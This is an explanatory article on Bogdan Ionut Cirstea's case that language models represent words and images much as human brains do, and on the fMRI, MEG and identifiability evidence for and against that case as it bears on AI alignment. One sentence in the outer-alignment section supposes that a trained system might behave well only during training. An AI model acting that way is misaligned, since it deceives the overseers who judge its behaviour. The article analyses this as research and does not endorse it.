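# Bogdan Ionut Cirstea on the similarity between brains and language models, and what it implies for AI alignment

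## Who Cirstea is and how brains and language models are compared

Bogdan Ionut Cirstea is an independent AI safety researcher who, since June 2023, has collected findings that neural networks represent language and images much as human brains do. Cirstea takes these findings as a reason for some optimism about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. If a language model (a neural network that learns by predicting text) already has something like human concepts, people may find it easier to tell it what they want. Cirstea's case is spread across short posts and comments, mainly on the forum LessWrong and mostly from 2023 and 2024. It relies on other researchers' measurements, so its strength depends heavily on their methods.

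### Background and public work

Cirstea trained in machine learning. The publication list *Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea*, on the bibliographic site CSAuthors, includes a 2018 doctoral thesis on handwriting recognition with deep neural networks and quantum computing. Cirstea then held a postdoctoral post on a Leverhulme Trust grant, and the work moved towards psychology. Cuzzolin, Morelli and colleagues, including Cirstea, argued in *Knowing me, knowing you* (2020) for giving machines a limited theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. Langley, Cirstea and colleagues then reviewed theory of mind across cognitive science, neuroscience and AI in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (2022). Both papers list affiliations in engineering at Oxford Brookes University and in psychiatry at Cambridge.

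Cirstea has no publicly recorded neuroscience training beyond that collaboration. In a November 2023 project proposal, *How promising is automating alignment research?*, Cirstea mentions a PhD and postdoc in machine learning and about a year of full-time alignment research, but no degree in neuroscience.

Cirstea's LessWrong posts are largely linkposts, which share someone else's paper, often with little beyond the abstract. They show what Cirstea thought worth reading, but readers have to look in the comments for Cirstea's own conclusions. One of the first linked to Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, which tests whether larger language models predict brain recordings better. In the same month Cirstea posted *Large Language Models Converge on Brain-Like Word Representations*, then *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, which treats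 artificial networks as a language for stating testable theories of the brain, and then *Mapping Brains with Language Models*, a survey of more than 30 studies. In July 2023 Cirstea linked to a paper on a linguistic space that speakers' and listeners' brains share in conversation, and another that used brain recordings to interpret a video model. Cirstea posted two papers on vision in August, one on how brain prediction scales and one on human category perception, and *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* in September. In March 2024 Cirstea posted *MindEye2*, on reconstructing the images a person saw from an hour of brain scanning.

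A few linkposts are not about brains. *Rosetta Neurons* (June 2023) is about units that recur across networks, and *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (August 2023) is about image-related units in models trained only on text. The title most directly about alignment is *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (November 2023).

Cirstea also led a 2023 project at AI Safety Camp, a programme for part-time research teams. The project trained language models further on brain recordings of people judging moral scenarios. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) report the outcome in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* and credit Cirstea with most of the conceptual work. In 2024 Cirstea supervised work in SPAR, a mentoring programme for newcomers to AI safety research, and gave a short talk, *Validating / finding alignment-relevant concepts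 using neural data*, at a Foresight Institute workshop on neurotechnology.

Cirstea's other main interest is automating alignment research, which means having AI systems much like current ones do a large share of the work. In a comment from about 2026, Cirstea lists cheap ways of making models safer and still includes the use of brain data, "more speculatively", at the end.

### Representations and what fMRI records

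A representation is the pattern of activity, in a brain or a network, that stands for an input such as a word or an image. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents every word or piece of a word as a list of numbers. Anyone with the model's files can read these numbers exactly. BERT-large, one of the older models in the AI Safety Camp project, produces 1,024 numbers for each word or piece of a word at each layer.

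Representational similarity is the degree to which two systems' representations of the same inputs match. Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, point out that such a comparison works at an abstract level, so it can apply to systems that look quite different in their lower-level detail. That is what makes it possible to set a brain beside a computer program at all. (Their own term is "representational alignment", which has nothing directly to do with AI alignment.)

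Brains are much harder to read. Many of the studies that Cirstea links use functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, which measures the activity of neurons only indirectly. When neurons in a region become more active, fresh blood flows in over the next few seconds, and the scanner detects the change in the blood's oxygen level. It takes one measurement for each voxel, a small volume typically a few millimetres across that holds hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Neighbouring groups of neurons that respond to different things are therefore combined into one number.

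The scans also blur timing. In the AI Safety Camp recordings, the scanner took one measurement every two seconds, long enough for an ordinary speaker to say several words, and the blood response peaks about five seconds after the activity that caused it. So researchers have to decide which measurements belong to which stretch of text. The team's February 2024 LessWrong write-up, *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, lists four options they tried for a short story: the average over all time points, the middle one, the last one with an allowance for the lag, and the points that match the ends of the story's four sentences.

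The same write-up describes other difficulties with the data. The raw scans could contain more than 200,000 voxels and had artefacts from eyes, noses and skulls, and people's heads differ in size. Only one member of the team, Seong Hah Cho, was an expert in handling such data. The team gave up on the raw scans and used a version that another group had already reduced to 1,024 brain regions. No later analysis, including the comparison with a model, can recover what the scanner missed. fMRI can show that a region responds differently to two sentences, but not what computation produced the difference.

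### Encoding models and BrainScore

Researchers most often compare brains and language models using an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain responses from a network's activations on the same input. They need a mapping like this because no voxel in a brain scan corresponds to any particular number inside a language model.

A person in the scanner reads or listens to a text, and the researchers run the same text through the language model. They save the activations from one layer, match them to the scanner's slower timing and allow for the delay in the blood response. They set aside part of the text for testing and fit the regression on the rest.

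For one voxel, let y be the column of measured responses, one for each time point. Let X be the table of activations, with a row for each time point and a column for each of the layer's features. The researchers want a column of weights w, one weight per feature, such that the prediction Xw comes close to y. Ridge regression picks the weights that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the total squared error of the predictions. The second grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets how strongly it penalizes large weights. Without this penalty, the regression would fit the noise, because a layer may have a thousand or more features, many of them near-copies, while the measurements are noisy and limited in number. Researchers usually choose λ by trying several values on part of the fitting data, and they repeat the procedure for every voxel.

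The test uses the text they set aside. The fitted weights give a predicted response for each time point, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses. Antonello and colleagues score their encoding models by correlation on held-out data in this way. Karpov and colleagues call the resulting figure a BrainScore, which they calculate layer by layer and then combine into one number for the model. (Brain-Score, with a hyphen, is also the name of a public benchmark that ranks models by such measures.)

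A correlation of 1 means that prediction and measurement rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Real scores are much closer to 0 than to 1. The three models that Karpov and colleagues scored averaged between 0.17 and 0.27 before any further training. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for, so a score of 0.3 corresponds to 9 per cent.

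A low score may partly reflect noise in the measured signal, which no model could predict. The noise ceiling is the highest score any model could reach given that noise. Researchers can estimate it by playing the same passage to a person several times and checking how well the responses agree. If half of a voxel's variation is noise, a perfect model of the other half would reach a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, and a model that scores 0.3 would reach about 42 per cent of that ceiling. If the ceiling were 0.35, the same score would be close to the best possible. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without its ceiling, and scores from datasets with different amounts of noise are not directly comparable.

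The regression can also rescale and mix the network's features freely. A high score means that some weighted sum of them tracks the voxel's activity. It does not show that the features have the same importance in the network as in the brain, or that they serve the same purpose.

### Decoding

Decoding works in the opposite direction, using brain responses to predict either the network's representations or the stimulus itself. The regression can be much the same with X and y swapped, so that it takes voxel responses and estimates the network's list of numbers for, say, the word "dog". Researchers often check that estimate by comparing it with the network's real lists for "dog" and for some other word, and counting how often the right one is closer. Guessing would succeed half the time. *MindEye2* uses decoding to recover images.

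The two directions can give different impressions of the same data. A few informative voxels may be enough to decode which word a person heard, even if the network's features poorly predict most of the brain's activity.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, compares the brain and the model without fitting a translation between them. Within each system, the researcher measures the distance between the representations of every two items in a set. This gives one table of distances for the brain and one for the model, and the score is the correlation between the two tables. The model can have 1,024 numbers per item and the brain 5,000 voxels, because each table contains only distances between the same items.

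For example, the four items dog, wolf, car and truck form six pairs. The distances below are invented, and the ranks run from the closest pair (1) to the farthest (6).

| Pair | Model distance | Model rank | Brain distance | Brain rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| dog–car | 0.8 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |
| dog–truck | 0.6 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| wolf–car | 0.7 | 4 | 0.7 | 5 |
| wolf–truck | 0.9 | 6 | 0.8 | 6 |
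| car–truck | 0.3 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |

Both systems place the two animals close together, as they do the two vehicles, and put the animals far from the vehicles. Their rankings differ only in whether dog–car or wolf–car is the wider gap. Researchers often correlate the ranks rather than the raw distances, because a distance of 0.6 in a network need not mean the same as 0.6 in a brain. The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in rank for a pair and n is the number of pairs. Here there are six pairs, and two of them differ by one rank each, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94.

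With four items, such a figure would be very weak evidence. There are only 24 ways to assign the four names to the four positions, so even a perfect match would occur by chance about once in 24 tries. A study with 100 items compares 4,950 pairs, so a close match is far less likely to occur by chance.

RSA compares the distances between items in a brain with those in a language model, so even a convincing score leaves open whether the same mechanism produced them. A child may learn that dogs resemble wolves by looking at them, while a language model may learn it from the similar contexts in which the two words appear.

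### From similar representations to easier alignment

Two further ideas connect these measurements to AI safety. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that the world's structure leads many kinds of mind to form roughly the same concepts. If it is right, a network trained on human text or photographs should learn something close to the human concept of a tree without anyone building that concept in.

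Outer alignment is the problem of specifying a training goal that matches what people want. Even if this problem were solved, the trained system might not pursue that goal and might behave well only during training.

Cirstea drew the connection to alignment in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, written no earlier than mid-2023 to judge by the papers it cites. Cirstea notes that the linguistic representations of models and people overlap, adds that the trend with model size looks favourable, and concludes that "outer alignment will likely be solved by default for LMs". Cirstea gives "Helpful, Harmless, Honest" as examples of abstract, alignment-relevant concepts that a system could ground in language, but concedes that making a model's grasp of its task robust "seems hard". The argument is that language models represent words and images much as brains do and therefore share many human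 concepts, which will make it easier for people to specify what they want and to align the models with it.

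## The findings in language and vision, and what the scores can show

In a 2023 comment on LessWrong, Cirstea gave a sceptic a list of about fifteen papers and wrote that no single paper was definitive. Cirstea had been persuaded by the accumulated evidence of dozens of papers, which used varying methods and several kinds of brain recording. The strength of that evidence depends on how independent the papers are, because studies that share a method can also share its faults.

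### Language models and brain recordings

The main evidence on model size comes from Antonello and colleagues. They used fMRI recordings of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of English podcasts, and fitted encoding models to open language models with at least 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each doubling of model size improved prediction by about the same amount. Between 125 million and 30 billion parameters, the average correlation across the cortex rose by about 15 per cent in relative terms, which would take a correlation of 0.20 to 0.23. Fitting the regression on ten times as many stories raised the score by 122 per cent, far more than the 240-fold increase in model size did.

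The gain stopped above about 30 billion parameters, and Antonello and colleagues suspect that the regression caused this rather than the models. They entered every feature at four time delays to allow for the slow blood response. The 30-billion-parameter model has 7,168 features, so the regression had to fit 28,672 weights for each voxel. The next larger model in the family has 9,216 features, which requires 36,864 weights, more than the roughly 33,000 time points available to fit them.

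Their predictions came close to the noise ceiling in the precuneus and the higher auditory cortex, but fell much further short of it in the angular gyrus, a region that researchers usually associate with high-level language. Cirstea's linkpost quotes the senior author's reaction ("this is insane to me") to voxels with correlations above 0.75. That figure describes individual well-predicted voxels, not an average across voxels. The researchers had also averaged the test responses over repeated listenings, which removes much of the noise.

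Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Converge on Brain-Like Word Representations*, mapped in the other direction, from brain to model. They estimated a brain response for each word that people read or heard. One of their methods, Procrustes analysis, rotated the whole set of brain responses to bring it as close as possible to the model's representations of the same words. A rotation preserves the distances between words, so it cannot reshape the data as freely as a regression can. They then checked, for words left out of the fitting, whether the right word was among the ten nearest to the rotated brain response.

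They tried this with 14 models from three families, BERT, GPT-2 and OPT, and larger models did better. With the best model, the right word was among the top ten about 25 per cent of the time. Chance is less than 1 per cent on the recordings of eight people reading from a Harry Potter book, which contain 1,291 different words, and 2.6 per cent on those of 19 people listening to stories, which contain 381. A better baseline is fastText, an older method that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. It reaches about 6 per cent on both datasets, so part of the improvement over chance doesn't require a large language model.

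Li and colleagues later softened their presentation. The first version, which Cirstea linked, used a third dataset and stated in its abstract that "human-like representations arise in large language models". The published version, *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, drops that sentence from the abstract and corrects a caption that had equated a 25 per cent hit rate with decoding half of all concepts. The trend with model size stayed the same. The researchers concede that the slow fMRI signal, which they had to smooth to get a response for each word, may have introduced confounds.

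Cirstea also linked to a more guarded survey, *Mapping Brains with Language Models*, which covers 10 datasets and 8 metrics. Its three authors, who also worked on the Li study, found some of the metrics too lenient. They called the accumulated evidence ambiguous, but saw "grounds for cautious optimism" in the correlations with model size and quality.

### Vision

Larger vision networks also predict brain responses better. *Applicability of scaling laws to vision encoding models* (2023), which Cirstea also linked, describes an entry to the Algonauts Project 2023 Challenge, a contest to predict the fMRI responses of people looking at images. The entrants used vision networks of 86 million to 4.3 billion parameters, and their predictions were more accurate with larger networks and more brain data. The contest scored only predictive accuracy, so the result doesn't show which properties of the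 images the predictions relied on.

In *AlignedCut* (2024), Yang, Gee and Shi mapped the features of several vision networks into a common space by using them to predict fMRI responses, then grouped the features. Networks trained for different purposes shared groups of features, which matched different brain regions and picked out meaningful parts of images. This is closer to what Cirstea needs than a single score, because it links particular features to particular visual concepts. But the brain data defined the common space, so some of the match with brain regions may come from the method.

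### What 2025 and 2026 added

fMRI is too slow to show in what order the brain processes a word. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the magnetic fields of brain activity many times a second. Three people listened to 10 hours of audiobooks. The conference abstract by Raugel and colleagues counts 17 language models, and the full text counts 22.

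For nine layers of each model, the researchers measured how well the brain signal predicted the layer's activations at each moment around the start of a word, and noted when the match peaked. Deeper layers matched later brain responses. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its peak was 0.99. This figure describes the order in which the nine layers peaked, not the share of brain activity that the models account for. Untrained versions of the models showed no such order.

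The order also depended on model size and context length. In Pythia, a family of models that differ only in size, the correlation rose from a non-significant 0.44 at 14 million parameters to 0.96 at 12 billion, with little further gain among the largest. In one Llama model, it rose from 0.19 with a context of one word to 0.93 with a context of 1,000 words. Models that process text in both directions at once matched the brain about as well overall but followed its order much less closely. So two models can have similar scores even if only one processes language in a brain-like sequence.

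Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data More Poorly*, challenge the claim that larger models are more brain-like. Larger models usually have more features, and a regression with more features is more likely to include a useful one. To separate this effect from the effect of learning, they compared trained Pythia models with untrained, randomly weighted ones of the same size. Even a random network mixes each word with the words before it in thousands of ways, and some of these mixtures correlate with the data by chance.

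Larger untrained models also predicted better on four of five datasets of reading times and brain scans. Lin and colleagues subtracted the untrained model's score from the trained model's. The difference shrank significantly with model size in 14 of 20 comparisons, and on three datasets it fell to zero at a few billion parameters. The decline persisted when they used ridge regression, and they found little sign that a noise ceiling explained it.

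This is a serious problem for the favourable trend with model size that Cirstea cites, but it does not settle the matter. Lin and colleagues averaged their fMRI signals over whole language regions, whereas Antonello and colleagues fitted each voxel separately with far more data per person. Antonello and colleagues also argue that extra features by themselves make prediction worse. Raugel and colleagues ran their regression from the brain to the model, so every model had the same number of predictors, and they cut each model's activations to 50 components. They still found that similarity rose with size in the Pythia family, which Lin and colleagues also used. The disagreement may therefore come from the recordings or the direction of the regression, and someone would have to run both analyses on the same data to find out.

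Simpler properties of the text can also produce high scores. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What are large language models mapping to in the brain?*, examined a widely used fMRI dataset in which people read short passages. Sentence length, sentence position and fixed representations of single words, with pronouns replaced by what they refer to, explained most of the trained models' scores. Sentence structure added only a little. A model could therefore get part of its score just by tracking its position in the passage. The fixed word representations do carry meaning, so Cirstea could reasonably count them as shared semantics, but that kind of similarity doesn't require a modern language model.

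Training also increases similarity to the brain only up to a point. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) followed models of eight sizes through 34 stages of training. Similarity to the language network, the set of brain regions that respond selectively to language, rose early and then levelled off, although the models kept getting more capable. It tracked formal competence, which is knowledge of the rules of a language, more closely than functional competence, which includes reasoning and knowledge of the world. AlKhamissi remained cautiously hopeful in an interview for the Foom magazine article *Language models resemble more than just language cortex*, saying that the models' similarity to the brain or to regions of it is "also getting better—probably". The finding is partly encouraging for Cirstea's purposes, because models acquire brain-like language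 processing with relatively little training, but the language network may be the wrong place to look for concepts such as harm or honesty.

López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025. They judged that most supported the view that models become more similar to brains as they improve, but that the evidence was "not uniformly positive". Their grading was qualitative and sometimes generous. For example, they counted as support a finding that models trained on only 100 million words already come close to the maximum similarity, and that further gains in word prediction add nothing. This is good evidence of similarity, but it does little to show that similarity keeps growing as models improve.

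The review also bears on Cirstea's argument from accumulation. Of the 25 studies, 22 used encoding models, and several reused the same recordings, including the dataset that Feghhi and colleagues examined. An error common to encoding models could therefore affect most of the literature. But the review also describes work in which similarity in language regions persisted after researchers controlled for single-word information and for success at predicting the next word.

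*Back to the Feature* (ICLR 2026) addresses a related weakness, that a single score does not show which of a model's features match the brain. The researchers used electrodes inside the skull to record people listening to a story. They then separated the model's mixed features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Before this step, the features that predicted brain activity looked much the same across regions. Afterwards, different features predicted activity in the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus, and the predictive features also differed before and after a word began.

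### From a high score to a shared representation

Antonello and colleagues state the usual inference that if an encoding model accurately predicts responses to many new stimuli, it "must use similar representations to the brain". Joseph Emerson collected the main objections to this inference in *Do Deep Neural Networks Have Brain-like Representations?* (2024), a literature review for the SPAR mentoring programme, supervised by Cirstea. The review begins with a point of logic from Guest and Martin's *On logical inference over brains, behaviour, and artificial neural networks* (2023).

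Guest and Martin argue that predicting the brain well does not show that a model does what the brain does. They grant that a model which does what the brain does will predict the brain, but inferring the reverse affirms the consequent, like concluding from a wet street that it has rained. Different mechanisms can carry out the same function, and so may predict the brain equally well. They add that anyone who accepts this inference must also accept that a model which works differently from the brain will fail to predict it. Yet researchers do not treat a network's superhuman memory as proof that it cannot predict brain responses.

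This is right as deductive logic, but few scientific arguments are deductive. A high score can still raise the probability of a shared representation if that score would be less likely without one. The size of the increase depends on the rival explanations, which is why the untrained networks of Lin and colleagues matter more than the logical point. If untrained networks predict nearly as well as trained ones, a high score is weak evidence that training has produced anything brain-like.

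In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues (2022) propose a rival explanation for the vision findings. People recognise objects mainly by shape, whereas many networks rely heavily on texture. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture are correlated, so that a lemon's outline nearly always appears with a lemon's pitted skin. A network that uses only the texture can therefore predict activity in a brain area that responds to the outline. Bowers and colleagues want experiments that vary one property while holding the others fixed, and they conclude that networks may predict well even if they have little in common with biological vision. According to Emerson, most scientists who published comments on the paper agreed that current networks are imperfect models of vision, but they disagreed about whether better training tasks would remove the difference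 or whether it is fundamental.

RSA, which compares tables of distances, has a version of the same problem. Dujmović and colleagues (2022) describe how two unlike systems can appear to match because of the items the researcher chose. For example, one system might register only whether something is an animal, and another only whether it is furry. Both would group a dog with a wolf and a car with a truck, so their distance tables for those four items would correlate perfectly. If a teddy bear and a beetle replaced the wolf and the truck, the first system would group the dog with the beetle and the second would group it with the teddy bear. The correlation would fall from 1 to −0.5, although neither system had changed. A larger set of items helps only if it breaks up such coincidences, and a set drawn from ordinary text or photographs will contain many of them.

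Grujičić reaches a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, arguing that a match in RSA does not show whether a network recognises objects by the same mechanism as the brain.

The scores also depend on the choice of metric. Emerson cites several studies in which the apparent similarity of networks and brains varied greatly with the measure, and a 2024 benchmark in which no similarity measure was best overall. Li and colleagues found the same trend with model size under regression, RSA and Procrustes analysis, so their result is less likely to be due to the choice of one metric. But they also found that similarity kept rising towards a model's deepest layers, whereas most of the studies in López-Cardona and colleagues' review found that it peaked in the middle. This disagreement about where in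 a model the brain-like representations are makes it hard to be confident about what models and brains have in common.

### Experiments that go beyond correlation

A stronger test is to use a model to control brain activity. Tuckute and colleagues did this in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), an early version of which was on Cirstea's 2023 list. They fitted an encoding model to predict people's fMRI responses to 1,000 sentences from a GPT model's activations. They then used the encoding model to rank a large collection of new sentences by predicted response, and showed the highest- and lowest-ranked ones to new participants. The sentences with high predictions strongly activated the language areas, and those with low predictions suppressed them.

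This is the best reply to the objection that the scores are mere correlations, because a model that relied on an accidental feature of the original data would probably have failed with new sentences and new people. Emerson accepts that the method is better than plain prediction, but objects that the new sentences came from a collection of existing text, so features that go together in ordinary language may have gone together there too. The measure was also fairly coarse. Tuckute and colleagues predicted and controlled how strongly the language areas responded, which depended largely on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. A model can predict that without sharing the detailed pattern a brain uses to distinguish one concept from another.

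*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) instead reports an experiment that altered the models. The researchers trained one version of a model to predict brain recordings less well while keeping its ability to predict text. A control version had comparable training but kept its similarity to the brain. The first version did worse on linguistic tasks across multiple combinations of models and datasets. So at least some of what helps a model predict brain recordings also helps it with language, which would be surprising if the scores reflected only sentence length or a sentence's position in a passage. The result does not show that the brain uses the same information in the same way.

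Emerson finished the review in November 2024, before most of these later results, and concluded that the available data provide "only weak evidence" that brains and current AI systems naturally converge on common representations. Emerson considered causal experiments such as Tuckute's the strongest part of the case, and worried most about the field's reliance on prediction and the unsettled question of how to measure similarity. Emerson expected researchers to resolve some of these disputes soon, but would "hesitate to make any major decisions" on the evidence as it stood.

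## Whether the similarity supports natural abstractions

If language models do represent words much as brains do, the structure of the world could be the reason, as in the natural abstraction hypothesis, but at least three other explanations could also be true. Which explanation is correct matters most for future AI systems that have less in common with people than today's language models do.

### What could explain the similarity

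John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, illustrates it with trees in *Alignment By Default* (2020). The exact positions of a tree's molecules barely affect anything far away, because noise drowns out their effects. The concept "tree" keeps the information that still matters at a distance, so it should be useful to a system with limited memory. If this explains the similarity between brains and language models, brain-like concepts should also appear in networks with very different designs and goals, even those that learned nothing from people. But *Abstractions are not Natural* points out that the hypothesis covers only systems in similar environments and under similar constraints. For example, a mind that could track every molecule would not need the concept of a tree.

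The similarity could also come from a shared objective. If the brain learns language by predicting the next word, as language models do, the representations that best predict words should also match the brain best. Or models may have human concepts because people wrote their training text, in which case the similarity should weaken in systems that learn from sources such as raw sensor data. Language models may also pick up so many useful properties of text that some mixture of those properties would fit almost any data about language, including brain recordings.

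These explanations can all be partly true, but only the one based on the world's structure supports the strong form of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

Cirstea discussed some of them in replies under the June 2023 linkpost to the paper by Li and colleagues. One commenter suggested that brains and models both have to connect symbols to meanings, and that natural solutions to this problem may have much in common. They objected to calling such solutions "brain-like", since a program that adds numbers by the method taught in school isn't human-like either. Cirstea noted that several papers attribute the similarity to prediction, and linked to one that disputes this.

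That paper is Antonello and Huth's *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024). They measured how well 97 representations from language models, translation models and other language software each predicted the fMRI responses of five people listening to stories. These scores correlated at 0.85 with how well the representations predicted the next word. But they also correlated at 0.86 with how well each representation predicted the other 96, and at 0.78 with how well it predicted the features of an English-to-German translation model. None of the listeners spoke fluent German, so the last correlation doesn't show that their brains were translating the stories.

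Antonello and Huth also compared layers within GPT-2 Small. The last of its 12 layers was the best at predicting words, but it explained no brain activity that the ninth did not already explain. They conclude only that these scores don't support the idea that the brain predicts words, not that it never does. Their own explanation, general-purpose features, is partly compatible with Wentworth's, because a natural abstraction should be useful for many tasks. But all 97 representations came from human language, so the study cannot show that a mind that learned from other sources would use the same features.

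It is hard to tell whether the similarity comes from the world or from people's descriptions of it. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, found that models trained only on English, Chinese or French represent meaning in similar ways. Encoding models fitted to listeners in one language also predicted the brain activity of people hearing the same story in another. This rules out the quirks of a single language as the explanation, but the similarity could still come from something human languages share. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, which Cirstea also linked, compared 21 models with knowledge bases such as WikiData. Larger models organised concepts more like the knowledge bases, but people wrote both the knowledge bases and the models' training text.

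Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that text, images and brain recordings share a common structure, but doubt that it reflects fundamental reality. For example, the English word "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster", and its Portuguese equivalent has much the same neighbours, although there are no dragons. Human culture is enough to explain this similarity. They suggest that much of the shared structure may come from the conditions of human life on Earth.

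### Features that recur across models

Networks with different designs and goals provide a better test. Cirstea's earliest linkpost of this kind was on Rosetta neurons, which recur across networks. Yao and Feucht (2024) explain in *Universality* that this means individual features match, whereas other claims of convergence concern only the overall pattern of similarities between items. In a comment from about October 2024, Cirstea added two papers that use sparse autoencoders to compare the features of different language models. These papers extend the evidence to language, but the models they compare had all learned from human text.

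In the linkpost *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Cirstea called a study of vision networks "among the strongest evidence yet" for the hypothesis. In the published version, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions (directions in a network's activations) from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions that many networks shared were also the most similar to human brain responses. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

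This is good evidence that a single shared objective is not the whole explanation, at least in vision. But ten dimensions cannot hold nearly the full range of human concepts, so the shared part may be quite coarse. Cirstea noted that some of the shared dimensions in later layers seem to represent high-level meaning. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) examined whether the shared features were mostly object categories or simpler properties such as edges and colours, because earlier work had left this unclear.

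The amount of agreement also depends on the input. Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, argue that networks resemble brains because both have converged on the same representations. They found that the inputs on which networks disagree most with one another are also those on which they differ most from brains. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, object that whether this method classes an item as agreed or disputed may depend on the other items in the set. They scored each image separately and found the most agreement on typical members of a category and less on ambiguous or cluttered images. If abstract concepts follow the same pattern, people and models would agree on obvious cases of harm but less often on borderline ones, where people most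 need to know what a model counts as harm.

### When training must lead to the same representation

Cirstea has also pointed to identifiability theory, which studies when a model's predictions determine its internal representations. In *Position*, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) argue that this theory can help explain why networks that learn without labels converge.

A typical language model turns the text so far, x, into a list of d numbers, f(x). It also has a list g(y) for each possible next word or piece of a word, y. The probability of y is

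p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now take two models that assign the same probabilities after every text. In each, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of y and some reference word y₀ is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), so this quantity must be the same in both. Choose d words for which the differences g(y) − g(y₀) point in independent directions. Make these differences the columns of a matrix G, and let G′ be the matrix for the same words in the other model. Then Gᵀf(x) = G′ᵀf′(x) for every text, and therefore

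f(x) = (Gᵀ)⁻¹G′ᵀf′(x)

A single fixed matrix translates one model's representations into the other's. The proof requires the lists f(x) and the differences g(y) − g(y₀) to each span all d dimensions (the diversity condition). Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, removed this condition and the requirement that both models have the same d. The linear map then connects only the parts of the representations that affect the predictions. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold in all models with the same predictions or in none. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

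Two representations can match up to a linear map and still differ in which texts they place closest together. Suppose a model places a text about a dog at (0, 0), one about a wolf at (0, 1) and one about a car at (2, 0). In another model, the second coordinate could be ten times larger for every text and ten times smaller for every g(y). Its predictions would be identical, but the dog text would now be closer to the car text than to the wolf text.

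Cirstea has asked whether such results extend to a brain that predicts words. If they did, we would have a mathematical reason to expect brains and models to share representations, but there are three obstacles. The theorem assumes the formula above, and nobody has shown that the brain uses anything like it. It also requires people and models to assign the same probabilities to the next word. Finally, it concerns a model's final representation, whereas Antonello and Huth found the best match with the brain at 60 to 80 per cent of the model's depth.

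The evidence that the brain predicts words has also weakened. Cirstea relied on *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein et al., 2022), which reported that representations of a word predicted brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before people heard it. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk et al., 2026) applied the same kind of analysis to the sound of the speech, which cannot predict anything, and found the same effect. Neighbouring words carry information about each other, so "Holmes" helps a regression reconstruct the "Sherlock" before it. The brain may still predict words, since it also responds more strongly to unexpected ones, but *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) notes that establishing this requires causal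 experiments.

Cirstea also linked to counter-evidence on the theorem itself. In *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability*, Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi (2024) showed that models with similar and nearly optimal losses can have very different representations. In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved that even a small divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee similar representations. One reason is that lowering an unlikely word's probability from one in a million to one in a billion barely changes a model's average loss, but it changes the natural log of that probability by about 6.9, which the representations have to account for. This is a serious problem for Cirstea's suggestion, because a brain and a language model could at best make approximately the same predictions.

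Even perfect agreement between models would not show that their shared concepts reflect the world. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes consistency across training runs from a match with some underlying truth.

Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) address concepts more directly in *Natural latents*. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. One agent's variable is a natural latent if it accounts for everything the observations have in common and can be determined from any one of them. The colour of a bicycle, for example, is visible in any small patch of its frame. The other agent's variable must also account for everything the patches have in common, so it must determine the colour too.

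This result gives conditions under which two minds can translate a concept, but it doesn't show that human concepts or a language model's features meet them. The guarantee still holds if there are small errors in those conditions, but it can fail if the agents' predictions agree only approximately. One of the two researchers said that anyone who applies the theory directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused".

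### The 2026 arguments against universal convergence

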